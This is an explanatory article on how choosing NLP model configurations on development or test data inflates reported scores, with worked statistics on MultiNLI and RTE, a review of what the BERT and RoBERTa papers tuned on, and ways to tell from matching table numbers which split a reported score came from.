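# Choosing configurations on development sets and reporting the scores as test results in NLP: how much it inflates them

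## What are development and test sets for, and how does choosing a configuration affect the reported score?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that work with human language, such as those that translate, answer questions or sort film reviews into positive and negative. Researchers compare these programs on benchmarks, which are shared collections of examples with the correct answers attached. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of examples a system gets right. Differences between competing systems can be small. Liu, Ott and colleagues reported in *RoBERTa* (2019) that their language model of that name took first place in July 2019 on GLUE, a set of nine English benchmarks, with an average score of 88.5 against 88.4 for the next system. Researchers usually try many versions of a system before they publish one. If they use the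 same examples to choose the version and to compute its published score, the score tends to be too high.

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, often more than a hundred million of them, until its answers match those supplied with the training examples. Developers must separately choose the architecture (how the network is laid out), the random seed that fixes the starting point, when to stop training, and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how big each adjustment is) and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). A configuration is one complete set of these choices, including the prompt if the system works from written instructions.

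Nobody can work out in advance which configuration will do best, so researchers train several and compare them. Comparing them on the training examples would be useless. Seldin (2026), in the textbook *Machine Learning: The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the extreme case of a program that labels each example by copying the label of the most similar training example. It makes no errors on its training data, because each example's closest match is itself, but it does make errors on new data.

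The standard remedy is to split the labelled data three ways. The system learns from the training set. Researchers compare configurations on the development set, or dev set (many papers call it the validation set), which they keep out of training. They score the finished system on the test set, which should play no part in choosing that system.

### MultiNLI

The running example here is the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, or MultiNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Each of its 433,000 examples is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the system must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. "He turned and saw Jon sleeping in his half-tent" entails "He saw Jon was asleep". "Met my first girlfriend that way"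 contradicts "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". "I am a lacto-vegetarian" is neutral towards "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", since the speaker may have other reasons for eating dairy.

Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker read a premise and wrote one sentence that had to be true, one that might be true, and one that could not be true, which keeps the three labels balanced. Four more workers then labelled each pair in the dev and test sets, and the label with at least three of the five votes became official. About 1.8 per cent of these pairs had no such majority, and standard scoring leaves them out.

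The premises come from ten genres, of which only five occur in the training set: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. The other five are the 9/11 Commission report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, and short pieces on linguistics from the periodical *Verbatim*. The dev and test sets each hold 2,000 examples from every genre. Each set thus has a matched half of 10,000 examples from the training genres and a mismatched half of 10,000 from the other five. No premise appears in more than one set. One point of accuracy on either half corresponds to about 100 examples. On the matched test set, always predicting the most frequent label gets 36.5 per cent, and the strongest of the corpus's original baselines got 72.4.

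The test labels are private, so researchers run their system on the unlabelled test sentences and upload the predictions to a server that returns a score. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes the first competition on the corpus. Teams could use the dev sets to tune hyperparameters and select models, but not to train. They could submit test predictions at most twice a day for two weeks, while a public leaderboard showed scores on a random quarter of the test labels. For the final ranking, the organisers took each team's two best systems from that leaderboard and scored them on the other three quarters. The public quarter thus worked as a second dev set, and the remaining labels did not affect which systems were chosen.

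That part of the test set was held back only during the contest. The corpus's website, *The Multi-Genre NLI Corpus* by Williams, Nangia and Bowman, directs researchers to permanent pages on the competition site Kaggle, which score every submission on the full test set. GLUE, which includes MultiNLI among its nine tasks, runs its own server.

Most papers include an ablation table, which removes or changes parts of a system one at a time to show what each contributes. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presents a language model that first learns from raw text, partly by guessing whether one passage follows another, and is then fine-tuned, or trained briefly, on each task. Removing the passage-guessing exercise lowers accuracy on the matched MultiNLI dev set from 84.4 to 83.9 per cent, a difference of about fifty sentence pairs. The paper's main GLUE table, however, reports test scores.

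### Three protocols

Suppose a team has trained twenty configurations on MultiNLI and wants one number for its paper. There are three common ways to get it.

- Protocol A: score all twenty on the dev set and pick the highest. Run that one configuration on the test set, once. Report the test score.
- Protocol B: score all twenty on the dev set and pick the highest. Report its dev score.
- Protocol C: score all twenty on the test set. Report the highest score.

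A and B pick the same system and differ only in the score they report. C may pick a different system, because a different configuration may score best on the test set.

The score from protocol A is unbiased, meaning that its average over many fresh test sets of the same kind would equal the chosen system's real accuracy on such data, though any single test set can be lucky or unlucky. Seldin explains why by considering what happens when one example is swapped for another from the same source. Swapping a test example doesn't change which system is chosen, because the test examples had no influence on the choice. For that system, a test example is therefore no different from any new example. But if a dev example is swapped, a different configuration might win. The winner is the configuration that happens to suit those particular dev examples, so its score on them is no longer representative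 of its score on others.

Suppose two configurations both have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and chance in the sampling of dev examples moves each one's score up or down by one point, independently and with equal odds. The higher of the two scores is 81 in three of the four equally likely outcomes and 79 in the fourth, so it averages 80.5. Protocol B reports this higher score, which is half a point too high on average. Protocol A scores the chosen configuration on fresh data, where it averages 80. Protocol C does on the test set what B does on the dev set, so its reported score also averages 80.5. The extra half point is selection optimism, the amount by which a chosen configuration's score on the data used to choose it exceeds its expected score on fresh data of the same kind.

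Test-tuning means choosing a configuration by its score on the same data that supplies the reported result, whatever that data is called. Both B and C are test-tuning. A team can also switch from A to C without noticing. In Seldin's example, a researcher tunes one kind of classifier on the dev set, checks it on the test set and dislikes the result. The researcher then tunes a neural network on the dev set, sees a better score on the test set and keeps the network. Each round followed protocol A, but together they are protocol C with two candidates, so the network's test score is biased.

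### How B and C became common

For a long time, NLP researchers usually compared all versions of their new model on the dev set and took only the main comparison, such as the best version against the best earlier system, to the test set. According to van der Goot (2021), in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, neural networks disrupted this practice. A network that trains too long starts to memorise its training data, so researchers commonly score it on the dev set after every epoch and keep the checkpoint (saved version) from the best epoch. They might settle a learning rate once, but they choose a checkpoint in every run. Each configuration's dev score is therefore already the best of several before anyone compares two configurations.

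Authors who noticed that their dev scores had become inflated could report them anyway, which is protocol B, or compare their versions on the test set, which can lead to protocol C. Van der Goot proposes adding a fourth split, used only for picking checkpoints. To check whether test sets were being used more, van der Goot had an annotator count how many of its own models each paper scored on test data, for 100 random papers from the 2010 and 2020 proceedings of ACL, the field's leading conference. It is unclear whether that means 100 papers from each year or 100 in total. Half of the 2010 papers scored fewer than four models, compared with only a quarter of the 2020 papers.

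The counting rules probably make the totals too low. They excluded extra random seeds and results in appendices, and counted a figure with more than ten versions of a model as ten. But more of the 2010 papers used datasets built for that one study, where repeated scoring does less harm because nobody else depends on the test set. The count also measures how many variants were scored on the test set, not whether those scores were used to choose one. Researchers can settle a design on the dev set and then score six variants on the test set only to inform readers, and the main number is still a valid protocol A score. It becomes a protocol C score if they use those six scores to choose which variant to put forward. The count cannot distinguish the two cases, and often readers cannot either.

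Hidden test labels pushed practice towards protocol B. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) scores every system through its website, and its successor, *SuperGLUE* (2019), allows only two submissions a day and six a month. The limit is meant to prevent protocol C, and it does that well. A modest search over six settings with five seeds each makes thirty runs, which would take five months to submit. The dev set is the only labelled data left for experiments, so researchers use it for ablations, comparisons and quite often the final results. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) describes the GLUE dev sets as a stand-in for the test sets for this reason.

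*EmbBERT* (2025), for example, which presents a language model small enough for devices with under 2 MB of memory, openly uses the GLUE validation split as its test split throughout, because the official test labels are not public and earlier work did the same. This practice inflates scores only when researchers also use that split to choose a learning rate, a stopping point or a design.

Many papers report results on both the development and test sets, in different tables or in different halves of one table, and do not always label which is which. Van der Goot's annotator, who had seven years of research experience in the field, often found that papers did not state which split a result came from, especially the 2020 papers. The annotator could usually work it out by comparing the analysis with the main results or by looking through the papers' code.

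### What BERT and RoBERTa selected on

BERT and RoBERTa are the most useful papers to check because many later papers copied their recipes. Fregonara and colleagues list both among works in which "tuning and final reporting is performed on the same labels". That description fits parts of both papers but not the main GLUE results of either. In Fregonara and colleagues' own experiments, this practice inflated scores by 0.2 to 2.8 points on three small GLUE tasks.

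For each GLUE task, Devlin and colleagues tried four learning rates and kept the one with the best dev score. They kept the batch size (the number of examples per adjustment) and the number of epochs fixed. BERT-large, the larger of their two models, sometimes trained unstably on small datasets, so they also ran several random restarts of it and again kept the best on the dev set. The scores in their main GLUE table came from the GLUE server, and according to a footnote, they submitted each model only once. They therefore followed protocol A about as strictly as the server permits.

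Fregonara and colleagues also attribute to BERT an exhaustive search for the model with the best dev score. That phrase comes from an appendix where Devlin and colleagues recommend that users search two batch sizes, three learning rates and three epoch counts, which makes eighteen combinations. They describe a different search for their own results. A user who follows the recommendation and then reports the winning dev score has followed protocol B, and much of the later practice may have arisen this way.

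BERT's ablation tables, however, contain dev scores for models that use the main model's hyperparameters, so a weak form of B applies to them. On MultiNLI the effect is too small to see. BERT-large scores 86.6 per cent on the matched dev set and 86.7 on the matched test set, and the smaller BERT-base scores 84.4 and 84.6. The dev figures in the table of model sizes are averages over five restarts, so they are not inflated by picking the best restart. The paper also reports that tasks with more than 100,000 training examples were far less sensitive to hyperparameters than small ones.

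The gap between dev and test scores is a poor measure of how much choosing a configuration on dev inflates its score, because the two sets can differ in difficulty. On a task of finding names in news text, BERT-large scored 96.6 on dev and 92.8 on test after tuning on dev. The older system ELMo dropped by nearly as much, from 95.7 to 92.2, which suggests that the test examples are harder. The metric can also differ between tables. For MRPC, a GLUE task about recognising paraphrases, the BERT ablations use accuracy and the main table uses F1, so the scores can't be compared.

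Liu and colleagues use both protocols in one table, whose upper block gives dev-set scores for single models. For each task they searched six settings (two batch sizes and three learning rates), trained for up to ten epochs, and stopped each run early according to its dev score. They then chose the setting with the best median over five seeds and reported that median on the same dev set. This is protocol B, and here the 2026 description is accurate. Using a median removes the advantage of a lucky seed, but the reported score is still the best of six medians, and the dev set also determined when each run stopped.

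The lower block gives test scores from the GLUE server for ensembles, in which five to seven models answer each task together. These scores belong under protocol A, though the search covered a slightly wider range of settings for the ensembles and the paper does not report the number of submissions. Comparing the two blocks does not measure the inflation, because the systems differ. On QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, the score rises from 94.7 on dev to 98.9 on test, mainly because the test entry ranks candidate answers against one another, which makes the task easier.

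Dev scores also guided RoBERTa's design before any of this fine-tuning, since its developers used the dev sets of MultiNLI and a few other tasks to compare ways of pretraining the model. Partly for efficiency, they chose a way of hiding words during pretraining that scored 84.0 on matched MultiNLI over one that scored 84.3, and a batch size that scored 84.6 over a smaller one that scored 85.2. Choices like these inflate the MultiNLI dev score little, whereas the later decisions to use more data and train for longer followed its rise from 89.0 to 90.2.

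| Results | What the dev set decided | Split behind the number | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues, main GLUE table | Learning rate; best restart for BERT-large | Hidden test set, one submission per model | A |
| Devlin and colleagues, ablations | Learning rate of the main model | Dev | B, weakly |
| Liu and colleagues, pretraining comparisons | Some of the design choices | Dev | B, in part |
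| Liu and colleagues, single models on GLUE | Six settings per task, stopping point | Dev, median of five seeds | B |
| Liu and colleagues, GLUE leaderboard | Settings from a slightly wider search | Hidden test set, ensembles | A, number of submissions unknown |

For matched MultiNLI, the score to quote from the BERT paper is 86.7, for BERT-large. The RoBERTa paper reports 90.8, but for an ensemble. For a single RoBERTa model, it reports only a dev score of 90.2, measured on the same examples used to choose the settings and the stopping point.

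## Why does the best of many scores overstate the configuration that earned it?

When researchers compare two configurations and luck moves each score up or down by exactly one point, the selection optimism is half a point. On a real dev set, the amount of luck depends on the number of examples, and researchers usually compare more than two configurations. A short calculation using the number of examples and the number of configurations gives a first estimate of the optimism. This estimate is too high because it assumes that the configurations are equally good and that their luck is unrelated, but both assumptions are easy to relax.

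### How noisy a single score is

Take one trained system with a true accuracy of p, meaning that it would get a share p of all possible examples of this kind right. On each dev example it is right with probability p and wrong otherwise. Seldin likens scoring such a system to flipping a biased coin to find out how biased it is. The share of heads differs from one set of n flips to the next, and its typical distance from p is the standard error:

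standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The matched MultiNLI dev set has 9,815 examples, excluding pairs without a majority label. For a system with a true accuracy of 85 per cent, the standard error of the score on this set is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 9,815) = 0.0036, or 0.36 points. The system would score between 84.6 and 85.4 on about two thirds of dev sets of this size and kind.

In RTE (Recognising Textual Entailment), another GLUE task, systems also judge whether one text follows from another, but the dev set has only 277 examples. For a system with a true accuracy of 75 per cent, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/277) = 0.026, or 2.6 points. The system would score between 72.4 and 77.6 on about two thirds of dev sets this size. Halving the standard error would take four times as many examples.

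This noise pushes scores up as often as down, so it causes a bias only when researchers compare several scores and keep the highest.

### The expected maximum

Suppose researchers train k configurations that all have the same true accuracy, and that for now the luck of each is independent, as if each had its own dev set. The scores then differ only through luck, so the winner is the luckiest configuration. Seldin compares this to a team that lets each archer shoot once and sends the one with the best shot to a competition. The more poor archers try out, the more likely it is that one of them hits the bullseye by accident and is chosen.

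With hundreds of examples, the noise in a score closely follows a normal distribution. The highest of k scores lies below some value x only if all k of them do. If Φ(x) is the probability that one normal draw lies below x, the probability that the highest of k independent draws does is Φ(x)^k. The mean of this distribution is about 1.5 standard errors above the true accuracy for 10 configurations, 2.0 for 30 and 2.5 for 100. This gap is the selection optimism.

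There is also a simple upper limit, where σ is the standard error:

selection optimism ≤ σ√(2 ln k)

To derive the formula, let M be the largest of the k noise terms and let t be any positive number. Then e^(tM) can't exceed the sum of the k terms e^(t × noise), each of which averages e^(t²σ²/2) when the noise is normal, so the average of e^(tM) is at most k × e^(t²σ²/2). Since e^(t × the average of M) is never more than the average of e^(tM), taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of M is at most (ln k)/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest when t = √(2 ln k)/σ, which gives the formula. The derivation doesn't assume that the noise terms are independent, so the limit holds even when they aren't.

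| Configurations compared | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Upper limit √(2 ln k) | Optimism on MultiNLI matched dev, points | Optimism on RTE dev, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.55 | 4.0 |
| 18 | 1.82 | 2.40 | 0.66 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 | 0.74 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.90 | 6.5 |

If thirty independent configurations each have a true accuracy of 85 per cent on MultiNLI, the best dev score among them will average about 85.7. The extra 0.7 points amount to about 72 sentence pairs. If thirty such configurations each have a true accuracy of 75 per cent on RTE, the best score will average about 80.3, and the extra 5.3 points amount to only fifteen examples. The row for eighteen configurations matches the search that Devlin and colleagues recommend to BERT users.

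The size of the dev set affects optimism much more than the number of configurations does. Going from 10 configurations to 100 adds only about one standard error. Picking the better of two configurations on RTE's small dev set produces more optimism than picking the best of a hundred on MultiNLI's large one. These figures assume that researchers list their configurations before seeing any scores. Choices made in response to earlier scores can produce more optimism than this formula allows.

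### Configurations share much of their luck

In practice all thirty configurations are scored on the same dev examples. If the sample happens to contain many easy pairs, all thirty scores rise together. Only luck particular to each configuration, not this shared luck, can affect which one wins.

To put this into the formula, split the noise in each score into a part common to all configurations and a part of its own. If the scores of any two configurations have a correlation of ρ, the common part accounts for a share ρ of the variance and the separate part for the remaining 1 − ρ. The common part averages zero and doesn't depend on which configuration wins, so the optimism comes entirely from the separate part:

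selection optimism = √(1 − ρ) × σ × expected maximum

With ρ = 0.8, the factor √(1 − ρ) is 0.447, so for thirty equally good configurations the optimism falls from 0.74 to 0.33 points on MultiNLI and from 5.3 to 2.4 points on RTE.

A correlation of 0.8 is easier to picture as disagreement between systems. For two systems with the same accuracy p, 1 − ρ equals the share of examples that exactly one of them gets right, divided by 2p(1 − p). At the accuracies used here, ρ = 0.8 means that exactly one of the two is right on about 5 per cent of the MultiNLI pairs (500) and 7.5 per cent of the RTE examples (21). Researchers who save each system's predictions can count these examples and estimate ρ for their own search. Seldin similarly notes that a long list of near-identical candidates adds little risk, because chance tends to raise their scores together.

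Correlation between the configurations' scores reduces the optimism, but it doesn't make the reported score more precise. The noise that the configurations share is still in the reported score, and even a single configuration's score on the RTE dev set has a standard error of 2.6 points.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured how far the upper limit can exceed the actual inflation. They found that their program, which tries many standard models on a table of data, was choosing among them by test score. For their 382 classification datasets, the upper limit, σ√(2 ln k), gave an inflation of 1.30 points with 40 candidates. They then reran a sample of the datasets, choosing on a validation set and recording every candidate's test score without using it to choose. Even when they counted up to 80 candidates per search, the best test score was on average only 0.27 points above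 the test score of the candidate with the best validation score.

Zhang and Zhao attribute this gap mainly to the shared test examples, but other causes probably contributed. For 40 candidates, the limit is a quarter higher than the expected maximum even when the draws are independent. The candidates also differed in quality, and the 0.27 points are the gain from tuning on the test set, which can differ from the selection optimism.

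### Real differences in quality

Configurations are rarely equally good. A learning rate that is far too high can ruin a system so badly that luck could not plausibly make it the winner. The more the configurations differ in true accuracy, the less winning depends on luck.

Let s be the typical size of the separate luck, σ√(1 − ρ), and let τ be the standard deviation of the true accuracies across the configurations in the search. If both follow normal distributions, the scores vary with a variance of s² + τ². On average, luck explains a share s²/(s² + τ²) of the winner's lead over the average configuration, and real quality explains the rest. The selection optimism is then:

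selection optimism = expected maximum × s²/√(s² + τ²)

Suppose the true accuracies of thirty configurations have a standard deviation of one point and ρ is again 0.8. On MultiNLI, s is 0.16 points, and the optimism drops from 0.33 to 0.05 points. On RTE, s is 1.16 points, and the optimism drops from 2.4 to 1.8 points. A configuration one point worse than another will outscore it on roughly 27 per cent of RTE dev sets but almost never on a MultiNLI dev set.

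The value of τ changes during a project. An early search over widely different learning rates has a large τ and produces little optimism. When the researchers later focus on a few settings that all work well, or vary only the random seed, τ may become very small, and the optimism rises towards the figure for equally good configurations. Late comparisons between small variants are therefore the most prone to optimism, and these are often the comparisons in an ablation table.

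### Earlier measurements

Statisticians studied this problem well before NLP had shared leaderboards, often using medical data with few patients and thousands of measurements per patient. Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, mention two of its names, "post-decision surprise" (from 1984) and the "optimizer's curse" (from 2006).

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested tuning on data with nothing to learn. They generated at least a thousand artificial datasets, each with 40 samples split equally between two classes and 6,000 random numbers per sample in place of gene measurements. Because the numbers were unrelated to the classes, every classifier had a true error rate of 50 per cent.

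With so few samples, researchers usually rely on cross-validation, in which they leave out part of the data, train on the rest, score the system on the part left out, and repeat until every sample has been left out once. Varma and Simon tuned two kinds of classifier to minimise the cross-validation error and recorded that minimum. It was below 30 per cent on 38 per cent of the datasets for support vector machines, and on 18.5 per cent for shrunken centroids. A single untuned classifier guessing at random on 40 new samples would have an error rate below 30 per cent only about once in 300 attempts. The comparison isn't exact, since cross-validation errors on so few samples tend to vary more than errors on new samples, but tuning clearly had a large effect.

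Varma and Simon's remedy was nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole tuning procedure for each held-out part of the data, using only the remaining data. The samples used to estimate the error then have no influence on the settings, and in their simulations this removed nearly all of the bias. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Stone had already defined the same procedure, and Varma and Simon's main contribution was to measure how large the bias could be.

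Choosing between methods can cause the same bias as tuning one of them. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, tried 124 variants of ten classification methods on real gene data after shuffling the patients' labels. Shuffling removes any real link between genes and disease but keeps the relationships among the genes. On data from a prostate cancer study, the lowest of the 124 error rates had a median of 41 per cent, so reporting only the best variant would have suggested a weak signal where there was none.

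Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used thirteen standard benchmarks instead of random data, including sets of medical records and images. They estimated the error rate of one classifier, which had only two hyperparameters, in two ways. In one, they tuned the hyperparameters once on all the data and then ran tenfold cross-validation with those settings. In the other, they tuned the hyperparameters again for each of the ten folds, without using the held-out data.

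Tuning once on all the data gave a lower error rate on all thirteen benchmarks, by between 0.02 and 1.19 points, and the difference was statistically significant on eleven. The largest difference was on a breast cancer dataset of 277 examples, the same size as the RTE dev set, where the error rate was 26.3 per cent with this biased protocol and 27.5 per cent with the other. In many cases the bias was about as large as the usual difference between competing classifiers, so it could change which one appeared best.

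### Optimism, gain and harm

People use the word "overfitting" for selection optimism and for two other amounts, so the three are easy to confuse. The first of the other two, the test-tuning gain, is the test score of the configuration chosen on the test set minus the test score of the one chosen on a separate dev set. The second, the harm, is the true accuracy lost by choosing a lucky configuration over a better one.

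The scores in this table are invented, which makes it possible to include the true accuracies that a real study would not know.

| Configuration | True accuracy | Dev score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| 2 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 79.2 |
| 3 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 80.9 |
| 4 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.4 |

A team that chooses on the dev set picks configuration 2. Under protocol B it reports 81.2, so the selection optimism is 2.2 points. Under protocol A it reports 79.2, which is close to the configuration's true score. Under both protocols the team misses the best configuration, configuration 1, and the harm is 1.0 point. A separate test set makes the reported score more accurate, but the team still ends up with the worse configuration.

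A team that follows protocol C picks configuration 3 and reports 80.9. The test-tuning gain is 80.9 − 79.2 = 1.7 points, the selection optimism is 80.9 − 78.0 = 2.9 points, and the harm is 2.0 points.

Any of these amounts can change without the others changing. If configuration 2 had scored 81.3 on the test set, both teams would have chosen it and the gain would be zero, but its dev score would still be 2.2 points too high. If configuration 1 had scored 81.5 on the dev set, a team choosing on that set would have picked the best configuration and suffered no harm, but protocol B would still have overstated its accuracy by 1.5 points.

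Only the test-tuning gain, which Fregonara and colleagues measured on real models, can be calculated from dev and test scores alone. It is never negative, because the configuration chosen on the test set has the highest test score. Selection optimism is positive on average but can be negative in a single study, because an unusually hard dev set may lower every score by more than luck raises the winner's.

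If the dev and test sets are the same size and come from the same source, the gain equals the optimism on the test set, on average. This is because a configuration chosen on the dev set has an average test score equal to its true accuracy, and choosing on either set gives equally accurate configurations on average. Choosing on a larger dev set tends to give a better configuration than choosing on the test set, so the average gain is smaller than the optimism. If the dev set is smaller than the test set, the average gain is larger than the optimism.

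Choosing the configuration with the highest dev score usually sacrifices less true accuracy than that score overstates. In the RTE example, with thirty configurations and a spread of one point in true accuracy, the best configuration is on average 2.0 points better than the average one, and the configuration with the highest dev score is 1.3 points better. Choosing by dev score therefore loses 0.7 points of true accuracy, while the winner's dev score is 1.8 points too high. Choosing by dev score is still much better than choosing at random. On MultiNLI, the same calculation gives a loss of only 0.03 points.

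A larger search can produce a worse system. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of their classifier, one with a single scale setting for all the input features and one with a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one exactly, so with ideal tuning it would never do worse. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features and 170 training examples, it scored better on the tuning criterion (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better), but its test error rate was higher, at 22.8 per cent against 16.7. The flexible version was significantly better on only one of the thirteen benchmarks.

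The smaller a candidate's lead on validation data, the more likely it is to have won by luck and to be no better than the model it replaces. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined the common rule of replacing a model already in use whenever the best of several candidates has a higher validation score. Sunaryono checked each replacement on separate data not used in the choice, across five collections of prediction tasks, some of them medical. When the validation score had risen by half a point or less, between 38 and 64 per cent of the replacements were worse than the old model or tied with it. When it had risen by more than two points, at most 4 per cent were.

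## What do identical numbers in the development, test and ablation tables show?

Readers of a paper can rarely see how its authors chose the final system, but they can compare the numbers in its tables. Sometimes the "test" column repeats the "dev" column, or the last row of a dev-set ablation equals the test score in the main table. The authors may have scored the system on one set and reported the result under both names. The match may also be a coincidence, so it helps to know how often matches occur by chance.

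### How often two sets give the same score

Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 85 per cent, and its developers score it on a dev set and a test set of about 9,800 examples each, like the matched sets of MultiNLI. Each score has a standard error of 0.36 points. The two sets contain different examples, so their sampling errors are independent. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.36² + 0.36²) = 0.51 points, and a typical gap is a few tenths of a point in either direction.

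Two printed scores agree when the difference is small enough to disappear in rounding. The chance of this is roughly the height of the normal curve at zero times the rounding step:

chance of a match = rounding step / (standard deviation of the difference × √(2π))

This is 0.1/(0.51 × 2.51), or 7.8 per cent, for scores printed to one decimal place, and 0.8 per cent for scores printed to two.

One match in thirteen is not rare. In the main GLUE table of the RoBERTa paper, a single RoBERTa model scores 90.2 on both the matched and mismatched MultiNLI dev sets, and a RoBERTa ensemble scores 90.2 on the mismatched test set. These matches are luck, since the scores come from three different sets of sentence pairs and the last one came from the GLUE server.

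The formula assumes that the two sets are equally difficult. If the test set is harder by one point, the chance of a match to one decimal place falls from 7.8 to 1.1 per cent. On the named-entity recognition task where BERT-large dropped from 96.6 on dev to 92.8 on test, a match would be almost impossible. Tuning on the dev set also lowers the chance slightly, because it raises the dev score.

An appendix by van der Goot lists the gaps between dev and test scores for two parsers (programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences), each tuned in two ways on data from nine languages. Half of the 36 gaps are larger than one point, and the largest is 4.9 points. But one parser scored 77.60 on both the dev and test sets for Arabic, and neither score was mislabelled.

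Matches in several rows are much stronger evidence than a match in one. The probabilities of chance matches in each row can't simply be multiplied, though, because much of the random variation in scores is common to the systems in a table, so a match for one makes a match for a similar one more likely. The last column below allows for this by assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the scores of any two systems.

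| Rows in which dev and test agree to one decimal place | Chance if rows are independent | Chance if scores correlate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 13 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 670 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 28,000 |

These chances apply when every row matches. With ten independent rows, the chance that at least one matches is 56 per cent, so a reader who searches a long table for a match will probably find one.

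How suspicious a match is also depends on how common mislabelling is. Suppose that one paper in fifty prints a dev score as a test score, and that this always produces a match. One match to one decimal place then raises the probability that a paper is mislabelled from 2 per cent to 21 per cent. One match to two decimal places raises it to 72 per cent, and three matching rows out of three, with correlated scores, raise it to 93 per cent. The one-in-fifty rate is invented, and a lower rate would give lower probabilities.

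On small sets, a match to several decimal places is weaker evidence that the development and test scores are the same result. If each set has 100 examples, every accuracy score is a whole percentage, and extra decimal places add no information. A system with a true accuracy of 85 per cent would get the same score on both sets about 8 per cent of the time.

### Patterns and their causes

If the "test" and "dev" columns of a long table match in every row, it can't be a coincidence. The most common innocent cause is that the real test labels are hidden, so researchers use the dev set as the test set.

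In *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) tested a training method that gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong. They used MultiNLI's mismatched dev set to decide when to stop training, and took the other hyperparameters from earlier work. They then scored the finished models on the matched dev set, which they called "MNLI Test", explaining that the original test labels are not public. The matched set did not affect when training stopped, and the label does not mislead anyone who reads the explanation. They noticed that their models did better on the test sets after more training, but kept their stopping rule because nothing in the validation data justified changing it.

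The label can still cause errors later. BERT trained in the usual way averaged 83.8 per cent on the paper's "MNLI Test". If another paper copied that number into a column of server scores, the column would mix results from two different sets, and readers could discover this only by checking the original. Dev and test columns can also be identical because an author pasted the dev column in as a placeholder and forgot to replace it, or because an evaluation script loaded the dev file twice.

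In an ablation table, the meaning of a match depends on which set the table names, if any. If both tables use the test set, the row for the complete system should equal the main test score, because it is the same system on the same examples. If the ablation table names no set, a match can help identify which one was used, as Van der Goot's annotator often did. The arithmetic supports this method, because scores from the same run on the same set must agree, while scores on different sets of MultiNLI's size agree only 8 per cent of the time.

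If a score in the ablation table matches the main test score, the authors probably ran the ablation on the test set. This inflates the main score only if they kept or dropped a component because of the ablation scores.

If an ablation is labelled as using the dev set but its complete system has exactly the main test score, then either the ablation used the test set, the main score is a dev score, or the match is a coincidence. If the main score is a dev score, it may be inflated by selection and is not comparable with other papers' test scores. If only the ablation is mislabelled, the main score is a test score, though ablation results on the test set may have influenced the design.

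| Pattern | Innocent causes | Causes that affect the result | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Test" equals "dev" in every row | Declared use of the dev set in place of hidden test labels | Pasted column, same file loaded twice, undeclared dev scores | Number of test examples, evaluation script, server entry |
| "Test" equals "dev" in one row of many | Luck | Copying slip in that row | More decimal places, saved predictions |
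| Ablation labelled "dev", complete system equals main test score | Luck | Ablation run on test, or main score taken from dev | The system's dev score elsewhere in the paper, server entry |
| Unlabelled ablation, complete system equals main test score | Ablation run on test after the design was fixed | Authors used the ablation to choose the design | Description of how the design was chosen, dates in the code |
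| Ablation labelled "test", complete system equals main test score | Same system on the same set, so a match is expected | Authors used the ablation to choose the design | As above |

Code is usually the best evidence of which set a score came from, because the evaluation script shows which file it loads. It isn't conclusive, since authors sometimes tidy their code before release. For a benchmark with hidden labels, a public leaderboard entry with the same score shows that the number came from the test set. A missing entry shows little, because teams need not publish every submission. Readers can also ask the developers, as NICOLASORZ did about a language model in *the results reported is on dev or test set?* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

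### Checking whether a score fits the set

You can sometimes tell from a score which set it came from. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of examples, so a small set allows only certain values. The dev set of RTE, a small GLUE entailment task, has 277 examples. A system that gets 208 right scores 75.1 per cent and one that gets 209 right scores 75.5, so no system can score 75.3. Only 278 of the 1,001 percentages with one decimal place from 0.0 to 100.0 are possible.

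RTE's test set has 3,000 examples, so a test score can be any percentage with one decimal place. The dev set has only 277, so a test score will match a possible dev score by chance about 28 per cent of the time. The main GLUE table of the BERT paper gives RTE scores of 66.4 for BERT-base and 70.1 for BERT-large. The first is possible on the dev set, where 184 correct answers give 66.4. The second isn't, because 194 correct answers give 70.0 and 195 give 70.4. BERT-large's score therefore can't come from a single run on the dev set, which is consistent with Devlin and colleagues' account that they used the server.

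The RoBERTa paper passes the same check. Its single-model RTE score, which Liu and colleagues label as a dev score, is 86.6, or 240 correct answers out of 277. No whole number of correct answers out of 277 gives the ensemble's test score of 88.2.

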